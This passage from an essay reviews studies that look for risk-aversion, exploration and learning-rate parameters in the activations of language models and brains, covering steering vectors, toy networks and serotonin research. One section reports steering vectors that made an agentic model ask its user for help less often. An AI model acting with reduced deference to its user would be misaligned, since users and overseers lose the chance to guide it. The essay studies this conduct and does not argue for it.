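Zhu and colleagues interpret these coefficients as the model's risk preference. But the quantity in the regression varied from gamble to gamble, as value does, while the experiment did not vary the model's risk preference. This suggests that the direction may code how attractive a gamble is, though they do not say so. A calculation supports this. For gambles drawn at random, as theirs were, the expected utilities for an agent with ρ = 1 correlate at 0.97 with those for an agent with ρ = 0.5, so the regression would have almost the same target for two models with quite different risk aversion.

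The steering results support the authors' interpretation more than the method does. Adding the vector made Gemma choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made Gemma choose it less often, across four gambles that covered gains and losses at high and low probabilities. The same method produced vectors that changed how risky Gemma rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Gemma completed sentences like "I think cheating on an exam", positive steering led to milder judgements and negative steering to harsher ones. There is no obvious reason why a direction that represents the appeal of a lottery would affect opinions about cheating.

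A direction for general approval might change both choices and ratings, since something that seems more attractive may also seem less risky. The researchers computed the vectors with a separate regression at each layer and picked the layer where steering worked best for each test, which was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. The results therefore do not show that any single direction changes both. A comparison vector, the difference between activity for words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect on choices, so not every risk-related vector changes them.

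A refit would help decide between the readings. If the vector raises ρ, the steered model should still refuse a 50% chance of $40 when it could have $40 for certain. If the vector makes gambles more attractive, the model should accept such offers more often.

### Directions from a model's own choices

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of finding a direction in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used two tasks from psychology. In the card task, the prompt states how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, the gain from each safe card and the loss from a loss card, and the model gives in advance the number of cards it would turn over. In the balloon task, the model gives the number of times it would pump a balloon, where each pump increases the reward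 but may burst the balloon. For both tasks, they measured the log-odds that the model gives a number above half the maximum.

They compared each direction's effect with the effects of eight random directions in the same model, and expressed it in standard deviations of those random effects ("control SDs"). They counted only effects above 3.5 control SDs.

Directions from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, with a median of 42 control SDs. The effect is smaller than this figure suggests, because random directions hardly change these models' behaviour. In log-odds, the four versions of these directions shifted choices on their own task by 0.75 to 1.77. A shift of 0.85 would raise a 40% chance of naming a high number to 61%.

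To find one of these directions, Kocielnik and colleagues showed the model 32 boards of cards, ranked them by how many cards the model expected to turn over, and subtracted its average activity on the lower 16 from that on the upper 16. The appendix shows that the boards in the two halves were not matched for loss cards or payoffs. Suppose a safe card pays 30 points and a loss card costs 250 and ends the round. A risk-neutral player should turn over 23 cards if there is one loss card but only 4 if there are three. The first board would probably fall in the upper half and the second in the lower half, although the player's attitude to risk is the same in both.

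The contrast therefore varied the number of cards worth turning over on a given board, which is a trial variable. To vary the risk parameter instead, the researchers would have to show the same boards after different contexts.

The directions barely transferred between tasks, which fits this explanation. When applied to the other task, they had only 7% of the effect (95% interval 3% to 13%) of directions from that task. For example, one direction from the balloon task moved the log-odds by 1.63 in that task but by only 0.03 in the card task. A general parameter for risk aversion should affect both tasks. This evidence is not decisive, because each task might have its own parameter. In people too, risk taking in one task only weakly predicts risk taking in another. The balloon results are also less certain, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers in that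 task.

### "Take maximum risks" and "flip many cards"

Another family of directions came from contrasting prompts with different instructions, so the context did vary. In one pair, one prompt began "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" and the other began "Be extremely cautious". These directions moved behaviour by a median of 6.2 control SDs, and the effect passed the threshold in 11 of 16 combinations of method, model and task.

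But the prompts differ in how many cards they ask for, as well as in their attitude to risk. To test such surface cues, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions in the same way from contrasts unrelated to risk. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards". Others contrasted large numbers with small ones in everyday questions, sentences about cards with sentences about boxes (with the same number in each), or a rating scale with ordinary prose.

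They then removed these components from the steering vector. If q is a surface direction of length 1 and v is the steering vector, the corrected vector is

v − (v · q)q

which has no component along q. With twelve surface directions, they first found perpendicular directions that span the same space and subtracted the component along each.

After this correction, the instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (interval 18% to 47%), and the own-choice directions kept 74%. The loss came from removing the cues about quantity, since removing the rating-scale cue or the card vocabulary made almost no difference. Used alone, the "many cards" direction changed behaviour on the card task more than the direction from "Take maximum risks" did (2.9 and 1.9 on the same scale), although its prompts never mention risk.

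The remaining 32% may be too small to matter. When the team repeated the test at doses from half to eight times the standard one, the corrected effect never passed the threshold for being considered real. A different averaging method gives a share of 14% instead of 32%.

The correction may also remove part of the prompt's real effect on risk taking. In this task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so a model that follows the instruction has to represent the large number somewhere. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may be part of the intended strategy. Their tasks cannot separate boldness from a preference for large numbers because a bolder answer is always a larger number. Asking how many cards the model would leave face down could fix this. A direction that makes the model bolder should then lower the answer, while a direction for large numbers should raise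 it.

A small overlap caused most of the problem. In one analysis, the correction shortened the instruction vectors by only 5% but removed more than half of their effect. A 5% loss of length corresponds to a cosine of about 0.31 with the removed space, which a researcher might easily dismiss as a weak resemblance.

Directions from descriptions of a risk-taking character, such as someone who seeks thrills, and from broader personality profiles changed how the models answered questionnaires about themselves, with medians of 6.6 and 8.9 control SDs. They moved behaviour past the threshold in none of 40 combinations. A researcher who had used a questionnaire to confirm the shift in risk taking would have been looking for a change in behaviour that did not occur.

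Even a direction from a suitable contrast may carry little of the prompt's effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues used the same texts as prompts, the effect was a median of 11 times that of the corresponding vectors at the standard dose, though larger doses narrowed the gap for some vectors. It would also be useful to remove the direction from the model's activity while leaving the prompt in place. If the direction carries the prompt's effect, removing it should return the fitted parameter to the value it has without the prompt.

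### A readable direction that predicts no risk taking

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, came closer to a matched design. They studied the realisation effect, a finding that people take more risk after a "paper" loss, which is still open, and less after a "realised" loss, which has been settled. They wrote pairs of prompts that contrasted open and settled outcomes in settings such as casinos and investments. The behavioural prompts asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

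The contrast varied the context, but the first step of the search had already failed, because settled losses tended to raise wagers across 25 language models, the opposite of the effect in people. Walsh and Barkett then looked for a representation of whether an outcome was open or settled, which is not necessarily a representation of risk aversion.

Researchers found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B using 756 pairs of prompts, then tested it on 756 new pairs. The settled version scored higher in 91% of the new pairs, and in 81% of the pairs that asked for a wager or an investment.

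Activity along this direction also correlated with wagers across prompts, but this relationship came from differences between scenarios. An increase of one standard deviation in activity went with a wager 84 francs higher (p < 0.00001). The prompts also differed in setting, in the sum at stake and in whether the earlier outcome was a gain or a loss. When the regression accounted for these differences, the estimate fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant (p = 0.78). Within pairs, the difference in activity between the two versions was almost unrelated to the difference in wagers (r = 0.07) or in risk preference (r = 0.001).

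Steering had no reliable effect either. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 francs when the researchers added the direction and by 12 francs when they subtracted the same amount. If the direction controlled risk taking, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects on wagers.

Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak push would have shown this reversal. This isn't certain, because noise of either sign could hide the effect of a very weak push. A check on a closely related direction suggests that the push was weak. When the researchers asked Gemma to label each scenario "realized" or "paper", steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. Without steering, its labels were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gemma's activity distinguished the two kinds of scenario, but the model hardly used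 this information even when asked directly. The failure to steer wagers is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-chosen direction could change risk taking. The researchers also tested only one layer of one small model and changed only the last token's activity at each step.

### Risk calibration and the urge to act

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for risk taking in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a language model acting as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files or ask the user for help. Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out a high or low level of five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using features of the model's activity, then converted the probe's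 weights into a steering vector.

The probes for risk calibration and tool use read the same layer and were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but their vectors had very different effects. The tool-use vector made the model search the web much more often. The risk-calibration vector made it ask for help less, without replacing those requests with other actions. In the reported condition, the share of scenarios in which the model used no tools rose from 38% to 70%.

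Yap concludes that the risk-calibration direction predicts cautious or bold behaviour but does not cause it. The probe's accuracy does not establish that the direction predicts behaviour, because the labels recorded which prompt the model had read, not what the model did. The direction could represent the wording of the prompts. Varying the context was the right contrast, but without a measured difference in risk taking between the two contexts, there may have been no parameter to find.

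All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, and Yap interprets this as a single "agency axis" running from deferring to acting. The axis appears only in behaviour. In the model's internal activity, the vectors were nearly at right angles, with no cosine above 0.09. The scoring probably exaggerates the axis too, because it counted any agent that never asked for help as fully autonomous, even one that had stopped using tools altogether. The vectors for risk calibration and persistence, which mainly made the agent less active, had the largest effects on this score. The measure of risk taking, the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, is also far from a fitted parameter. It would rise if the model became more willing to act in general, even if its sensitivity to risk did not change.

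In one of Yap's controls, adding the autonomy vector only while the model processed the prompt had a significant effect, but adding it only while the model generated its answer did not. A vector can therefore fail because of when the researcher adds it. Timing might also explain why Walsh and Barkett's vector failed in Gemma, although Gemma's architecture differs from that of Yap's model.

### Refitting, and better contrasts

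*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closest to the fourth step. It induced fear in language models in two ways, through the prompt and by steering their activity, and fitted a choice model to decisions between lotteries and sure amounts. The fitted ρ fell under both. The choice model also had free parameters for a constant and for the randomness of choices, so in principle it can separate a change in ρ from the other changes in the table above. However, the contrast was between fear and a neutral state, which gives a direction for fear rather than for ρ. Fear may change much else as well as lowering ρ.

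Even a prompt that mentions only risk aversion changes a model's features for other concepts. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) compared a model's features before and after an instruction to be 100% more risk averse. Features related to risk aversion changed most, but others changed too, including some for passive investing and for beta, a measure of how closely a share follows the market. The largest of these side effects was about half the size of the intended effect. The difference in activity between two such prompts would therefore include the side effects as well as the intended one.

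Fine-tuning allows a comparison between two levels of risk aversion without changing the wording of the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make investment choices with risk-aversion coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.0045. The coefficients estimated after training were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The estimated scale parameter also differed (1.00 and 0.72), so training may have changed more than risk aversion. A researcher could give both versions the same prompts and subtract one version's activity from the other's, but the resulting direction would show where fine-tuning has its effect, which need not be where a prompt has its effect.

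Several directions can steer the same behaviour, so successful steering with one doesn't show that it is the only one, or the one the model normally uses. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The different prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and these directions steered it about equally well. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that their own-choice and instruction directions were nearly perpendicular, and that removing either family's directions from the other's vectors left about 92% of the effect on behaviour.

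Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the differences in activity from each pair of prompts point in similar directions. If the differences between bold and cautious prompts point in very different directions, their average may not represent any common change in the model.

### An experiment for exploration

No published study appears to have localised a fitted exploration parameter in a language model. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) comes closest. It describes a direction that predicts when a model will switch from one cluster of related items to another. Activity along this direction increases as a switch approaches, so it tracks a trial-varying variable. Adding the direction still changed how often several models switched, though the size of the effect depended on the model and layer. Shifting a trial-varying variable by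 a constant amount can therefore change a parameter fitted to the behaviour, even if no unit encodes that parameter.

A matched experiment could use a two-option bandit in which the prompt lists past choices and rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) did something similar: it supplied the first choice in the history and measured how often the model then chose a different option. It also shows that the meaning of an option's name biases exploration, so the options need neutral labels that swap places between runs.

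Exploration can mean choosing more randomly or seeking out options that one knows little about. A choice rule with both is

log-odds of A over B = β × [(V_A − V_B) + ω(U_A − U_B)] + b

where U is the uncertainty about an option's value, ω is the weight on uncertainty, and b is a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Three histories are enough to show how the parameters differ:

- Unequal value: A has won 4 times out of 5 and B once out of 5. For a learner who starts with no preference between payout rates, the estimates are 0.71 and 0.29, with equal uncertainty.
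- Unequal uncertainty: A has won 4 times out of 8 and B once out of 2. Both estimates are 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.22.
- Tie: each option has won twice out of 4.

If b is zero, the log-odds are:

| | Unequal value (in favour of A) | Unequal uncertainty (in favour of B) | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10, ω = 1 | 4.29 | 0.73 | 0 |
| β = 5, ω = 1 | 2.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
| β = 10, ω = 2 | 4.29 | 1.46 | 0 |

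The researcher would write many contexts intended to produce more or less exploration, for example by varying the number of remaining choices, the goal or the player described. After each context, the researcher would give the model the same histories and read the log-odds from its scores before sampling. Only contexts that change β or ω in these fits would move to the next step.

The best time to compare activity is at the tie, when both options have the same value and uncertainty. The model should then be equally likely to choose either, whatever β and ω are. A unit that codes a trial variable from this choice rule should therefore respond equally after every context, unless the context also changes how the model learns from the history. Running each history again with the options swapped would average out a tendency to repeat the last choice.

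The direction should then separate held-out contexts, including some whose surface cues point the other way, such as a prompt that encourages exploration but mentions only a few remaining choices. Finally, the researcher adds the direction after a neutral instruction and refits all three parameters. If the direction lowers β, the first two log-odds should shrink by the same proportion and the log-odds for the tie should stay at zero. If it works like the switching direction, it should change b, and the model will start to favour the option it did not choose last even when the two options are tied.

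## Whether a fixed parameter must be encoded by any unit

An agent can learn at a fixed rate, α, without having any unit whose activity stands for α. This can be proved with two small networks that make the same choices, though only one has such a unit.

### Two agents with the same behaviour

In agent A, one unit holds the value of each slot machine. When the agent chooses a machine, that machine's unit updates by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with its terms rearranged:

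V(t+1) = (1 − α)V(t) + αr(t)

The unit's new activity is its old activity times one weight, 1 − α, plus the reward times another, α. Its activity does not change while the agent plays the other machine. A softmax then turns the values into choice probabilities, with β as the weight from each unit to the output. With α = 0.5, the unit's activity in the slot-machine example is the fast learner's value on each trial, and no other unit encodes the learning rate.

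Agent B has an extra unit, a gate, whose activity g multiplies the prediction error:

V(t+1) = V(t) + g × (r(t) − V(t))

The gate receives a constant input that keeps its activity at 0.5. Since g = α, the two agents have the same values after every history and therefore the same choice probabilities. No behavioural experiment can distinguish them, even though only B has a parameter unit.

One can always remove a unit whose activity never changes. If it adds to another unit's input, it always adds the same amount, which can go into the other unit's baseline. If it multiplies a signal, as B's gate does, one can multiply the signal's weights by the same number instead. Making this change turns B into A. A fixed parameter therefore never has to appear in activity, although training may still produce a network in which it does.

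The recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues trained by meta-reinforcement learning could easily resemble agent B, because every LSTM unit has gates. A gate's activity lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the gate's total input is zero, and representing a learning rate of 0.05 would require an input of about −2.94. A researcher who recorded the units' outputs but not their gates would see a network that looked like agent A.

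Interventions can distinguish the two agents. Setting g to 0.05 turns B into the slow learner, and setting it to zero stops B from learning. Agent A has no unit that controls its learning speed in this way. If a researcher adds 0.1 to one of A's value units after every update, as with a steering vector, the value gradually rises by 0.2. But each reward still loses half its influence with every further trial, so the agent becomes biased towards one machine without learning any faster or slower.

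This contrast is less clear in networks with curved response functions, where a constant push can move a unit to a flatter or steeper part of its curve and so change how strongly it responds to a reward. Steering could then change the fitted learning rate of a network that has no parameter unit.

### Moving α among the weights

If α has no unit, one might still expect a particular weight to hold it. In agent A, the weight on the reward is exactly α. But suppose the unit's activity is h = V/α instead of V. Dividing the learning rule by α gives

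h(t+1) = (1 − α)h(t) + r(t)

The weight on the reward is now 1, whatever α is. To keep the choices the same, the output weight has to change from β to αβ, because αβh = βV. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the output weight falls from 5 to 2.5, and the unit's activity doubles on every trial.

The reward weight did not make A a fast learner, so lowering it alone would not produce the slow learner. If a researcher lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the weight on the old activity at 0.5, every value is a tenth of what it would have been once the starting value has faded. Past rewards still lose their influence as quickly as before. The agent behaves as if β had fallen from 5 to 0.5, so its choices are more random but its learning rate is unchanged.

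A network can also do without the weight on old activity, 1 − α, which rescaling does not alter. For each machine, a row of 100 units stores the last 100 outcomes, and each new outcome from that machine shifts the stored ones by one place. The output weights are β times the weights that Zhang and colleagues derived for past outcomes. If every unit starts at 0.5, this agent's choice probabilities are almost the same as A's, because even with α = 0.05 the outcomes it has forgotten would carry only 0.6% of the total weight.

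| Agent (α = 0.5, β = 5) | Weight on old activity | Weight on reward | Output weight | Unit whose activity is α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | None |
| B | Set by the gate | Set by the gate | 5 | The gate |
| A, rescaled | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | None |
| Outcome memory | 1 (from the unit before) | 1 | 2.5, 1.25, 0.625, … | None |

In the outcome-memory agent, the learning rate α affects only the weights to the output. Two such agents whose learning rates differ tenfold therefore have identical activity in all 200 memory units whenever they have made the same choices and received the same outcomes.

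### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar case in a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board, but nothing in the program explicitly represented such a rule. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers several ways a program could come to play like this, and each has a counterpart in the search for a parameter's neural correlate.

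The chess program might contain an instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argues that the chess system would then execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Agent A executes its learning rule in the same sense. One could object that α, or a number calculated from it, is stored in the same file as the network's weights. Cummins answers a similar objection about stored programs by saying that the program file is a representation for the computer that runs the chess system, not for the chess system itself.

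The program could also bring its queen out early because of the order in which it evaluates its pieces. In one of Cummins's examples, it evaluates moves for its weakest pieces first and for the queen only if no other move scores well. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it reaches the queen too soon. Similarly, the Bayesian agent described earlier behaved as if it had a learning rate, although it used only a belief and a swap probability.

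In another example, a chess program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics, and good opponents respond by drawing out its queen. The cause of the queen's moves therefore lies partly outside the program. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks, which specify a location only in combination with the actual streets. A fitted α can depend on the task in the same way. For the agent that averaged a fast and a slow value, it was about 0.41 in one task and 0.14 in another, so there is no reason to expect a unit inside that agent to hold 0.41.

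Philosophers disagree about whether information of this kind counts as representation. Dennett called it tacit representation and gave the example of a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the calculator's circuits do represent how to add, because they carry information about adding and have the function of doing so. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, objects that such views confuse representation with what a system's structure disposes it to do. He asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one within the system.

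The disagreement makes little difference to a search for parameter units. On both views, the calculator can add without consulting stored rules of addition, and agent A can learn without consulting a stored α.

Ramsey's demand is harder to meet in agent B, where the gate's activity equals α but only scales the prediction error. Ramsey argues that neuroscientists call many states representations because they respond reliably to something and affect other states, although these states are only relays or causal links. On that view, even B's gate might not represent the learning rate. A researcher can avoid this dispute by asking whether a unit's activity follows α and whether changing the activity changes α.

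The second question matters because a researcher can often decode information that the system does not use. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that information is relevant only if later stages of processing can detect it, and gives an example from the lateral intraparietal area of the brain. Blocking a signal there with a drug made no difference to behaviour, although many researchers had assumed the signal was important. Suppose agent A had a spare unit with a constant activity of α and no outgoing connections. Across many such agents with different learning rates, the unit's activity would correlate perfectly with the learning rate, but changing that activity would have no effect.

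Shea also points out that a representation could be a property of a system's overall state rather than a separate part of it. A parameter could therefore be represented in activity even if a search finds no unit that encodes it.

It may be better to treat explicitness as a matter of degree, depending on how much computation it takes to extract the information. In agent B, one reading of the gate gives α. In agent A, calculating α requires two successive values and the outcome between them. If a win raises the value from 0.500 to 0.750, α is (0.750 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.5. Noisy recordings require many trials, as in the estimates from response kernels. So A's activity contains information about α, but only in how it changes over time.

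### Neuromodulators as parameter signals

The main reason to expect parameter units in brains comes from neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of neurons release over large areas of the brain and that change how other neurons respond. In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that each of four neuromodulators carries one quantity from reinforcement learning. OIST's *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, lists them:

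| Neuromodulator | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error δ |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α |

The quantity assigned to dopamine varies from trial to trial, while the other three are usually parameters in models of behaviour. The proposal makes sense as engineering. Without a gate, slowing learning in a network with a thousand value units like those in agent A would require changing 2,000 weights. A single gate that reaches all the units could slow learning at once and reverse the change just as quickly. This is useful only if the learning rate has to change, so it gives no reason to expect a gate for a parameter that stays fixed.

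Some of the best evidence for such a signal concerns serotonin and the learning rate, a pairing not in Doya's list. Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022), in *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, studied mice in a foraging task whose reward conditions changed. They used a model that adjusts its learning rate according to two forms of uncertainty. The mice's choices varied with both forms, and so did the activity of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Their activity also varied with both in a separate task in which cues predicted reward. When the researchers temporarily inhibited these neurons during foraging, learning changed as the model predicted for an animal that could not adjust its learning rate in this way.

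The inhibition result shows that the neurons affect learning, which a correlation alone could not show. But the neurons tracked uncertainty, which is a trial variable because the model updates it as the animal gains experience. The learning rate in such a model also varies. The experiment therefore supports a signal that adjusts the learning rate, but it does not locate the model's constants, such as those that determine how quickly uncertainty changes. The serotonin neurons may also supply an input to the gate instead of being the gate. Switching off B's gate stops all learning, whereas the simulated lesion removed only the adjustment of learning. This comparison is only suggestive, because inhibition may leave some of the neurons' activity intact.

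An earlier experiment activated serotonin neurons in mice instead of inhibiting them. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards apparent after long intertrial intervals* reports that stimulation made the mice learn faster from the outcomes of their choices, but only for choices that followed a long pause between trials. If serotonin controlled one learning rate for the whole animal, choices after short pauses should have changed too. Stimulation may instead affect one of several learning processes.

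Experiments on waiting are closer to Doya's original suggestion for serotonin. A higher discount factor γ makes delayed rewards worth more, so an animal should wait longer for them. *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons on patience* describes earlier work in which activating the neurons made mice wait about 30% longer before giving up. It then shows that the effect depends on the reward's probability and the uncertainty of its timing. This is compatible with a change in γ, because waiting is worth less when a reward is unlikely to come. However, an animal should also wait longer if it expects a larger reward, so the neurons could equally be signalling value.

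Two of the three researchers behind the uncertainty study later helped develop an explanation based on value. In *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues argue that theories based on reward, surprise or uncertainty each explain only some of what serotonin neurons do, and propose that the neurons carry a predictive code for total future reward. The findings in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* fit this proposal. In the dorsomedial striatum, serotonin began to rise about two seconds before an animal consumed a reward, and the amount released during consumption followed the reward's value. It also changed with the animal's internal state, which alters how much the same reward is worth to it.

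Other findings fit surprise or uncertainty better. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that serotonin neurons in mice responded to both positive and negative prediction errors. A neuron that tracked only the size of errors could appear to encode the learning rate if the animal learns as a Pearce-Hall model does. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* reported that serotonin in the caudate tracked the uncertainty of the motion when people judged the direction of moving dots. That task varied the clarity of a stimulus within single trials, so the signal is not specific to learning about rewards.

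*Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex is modulated by the recent history of visuomotor coupling* describes the uncertainty and value findings as consistent with serotonin regulating learning rates in the cortex. They may be, since a signal can carry a trial variable and still affect how fast other circuits learn. But this consistency is weak evidence, because findings that serotonin encodes value, surprise or uncertainty would all be consistent with that role.

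A task with three payout rates would be more informative. Suppose machines pay 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and these rates change equally often. The outcome variances are then 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. A value neuron should be most active at 90% and least active at 10%. A neuron that tracks outcome noise should be most active at 50% and equally active at 10% and 90%. If the animal learns as a Kalman filter does, its learning rate should be lowest at 50%, where the outcomes are noisiest, so a neuron whose activity rises with α should be least active there. The researcher would have to check this last prediction against the animal's fitted learning rate, and measure activity only after the animal has had time to learn the rates.

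### When activity has to differ

The two agents show that a parameter need not appear in activity if it never changes. If the parameter depends on context, activity has to reflect it, at least in a network with frozen weights.

A network's state is everything it carries from one step to the next. With the weights frozen, its choice probabilities and next state depend only on its current state and the new input. If two contexts left the network in the same state, identical inputs would then produce the same states and choice probabilities at every later step. So if the network's choice probabilities differ on identical inputs after two contexts, the contexts must have left it in different states.

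Suppose a network gives a machine the same value after a stable history and a volatile one, but a win then raises that value more after the volatile history. The network's state before the win must already have differed in something other than the value. There is therefore a difference for a matched design to detect, even in activity measured before the first outcome.

The argument does not extend to comparisons between agents, because agents can differ in their weights. Two copies of agent A with different learning rates can have the same activity before the first outcome. A search across agents for a neural correlate of the learning rate can therefore fail even with perfect recordings.

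It also leaves open what form the difference takes. The difference could be spread thinly over many units. Suppose the average activity of each of 1,000 units differs between two contexts by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is independent between units. A decoder that used one unit to guess the context would be right 52% of the time, but one that combined all the units would be right 94% of the time. Testing units one by one could miss this difference.

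The state may also record only which context the network is in. Consider an agent that keeps two values for each machine, one learned at α = 0.5 and one at α = 0.05, and updates both after every outcome. A context unit c determines which values control the choice:

log-odds of machine 1 over machine 2 = β × [c × (difference in fast values) + (1 − c) × (difference in slow values)]

The fitted learning rate is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.05 when c = 0, so the context unit correlates perfectly with α. But the unit works as a label that selects one of two learners, both of which run all the time. The orbitofrontal activity in the crab-fishing game could be a label of this kind.

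Setting the unit to an intermediate level would distinguish a label from a gate. If g in agent B is 0.275, halfway between the two learning rates, the latest reward has a weight of 0.275 and the one before it 0.199, as expected of a learner with α = 0.275. If c is 0.5, the agent averages a fast and a slow value, like the one described earlier. The latest reward again has a weight of 0.275, but the one before it has only 0.149, and no single learning rate fits all the weights. A researcher who steers a network should therefore refit it at intermediate strengths as well as at the two extremes.

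A transformer's state includes a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in the prompt, which later tokens use through attention. An instruction to be bold and an instruction to be cautious leave different caches simply because their words differ. The state-difference argument therefore holds trivially and does not show where a risk parameter might be. The information might stay with the instruction's own tokens until the model answers, in which case activity at the tokens in between could be nearly the same after both instructions. If the choice probabilities differ, activity at the answer must differ by the last layer, but by then the difference may also reflect the utilities of the options.

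Swapping part of the cache would show where the model gets the information. The researcher gives the model a bold or a cautious instruction of the same length, followed by the same neutral text and the same offer. Just before the answer, they replace the cached results for the bold instruction with those for the cautious one and leave the rest of the cache unchanged. They repeat this over many offers and fit a risk parameter ρ to the answers. If ρ moves to its cautious level, the model drew directly on the instruction. If ρ stays at its bold level, the later tokens had already picked up the information, and their activity is the place to search. An intermediate result would suggest that the model uses both.

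The argument is weaker for brains because their weights are not frozen. The state an animal carries from one context to the next includes the strengths of its synapses and how much transmitter its neurons are ready to release. Two contexts could change these differently but leave the same pattern of firing until the next outcome arrives. Presenting a neutral stimulus before the outcome could reveal such a difference, since the same input may produce different activity in circuits whose synapses differ.
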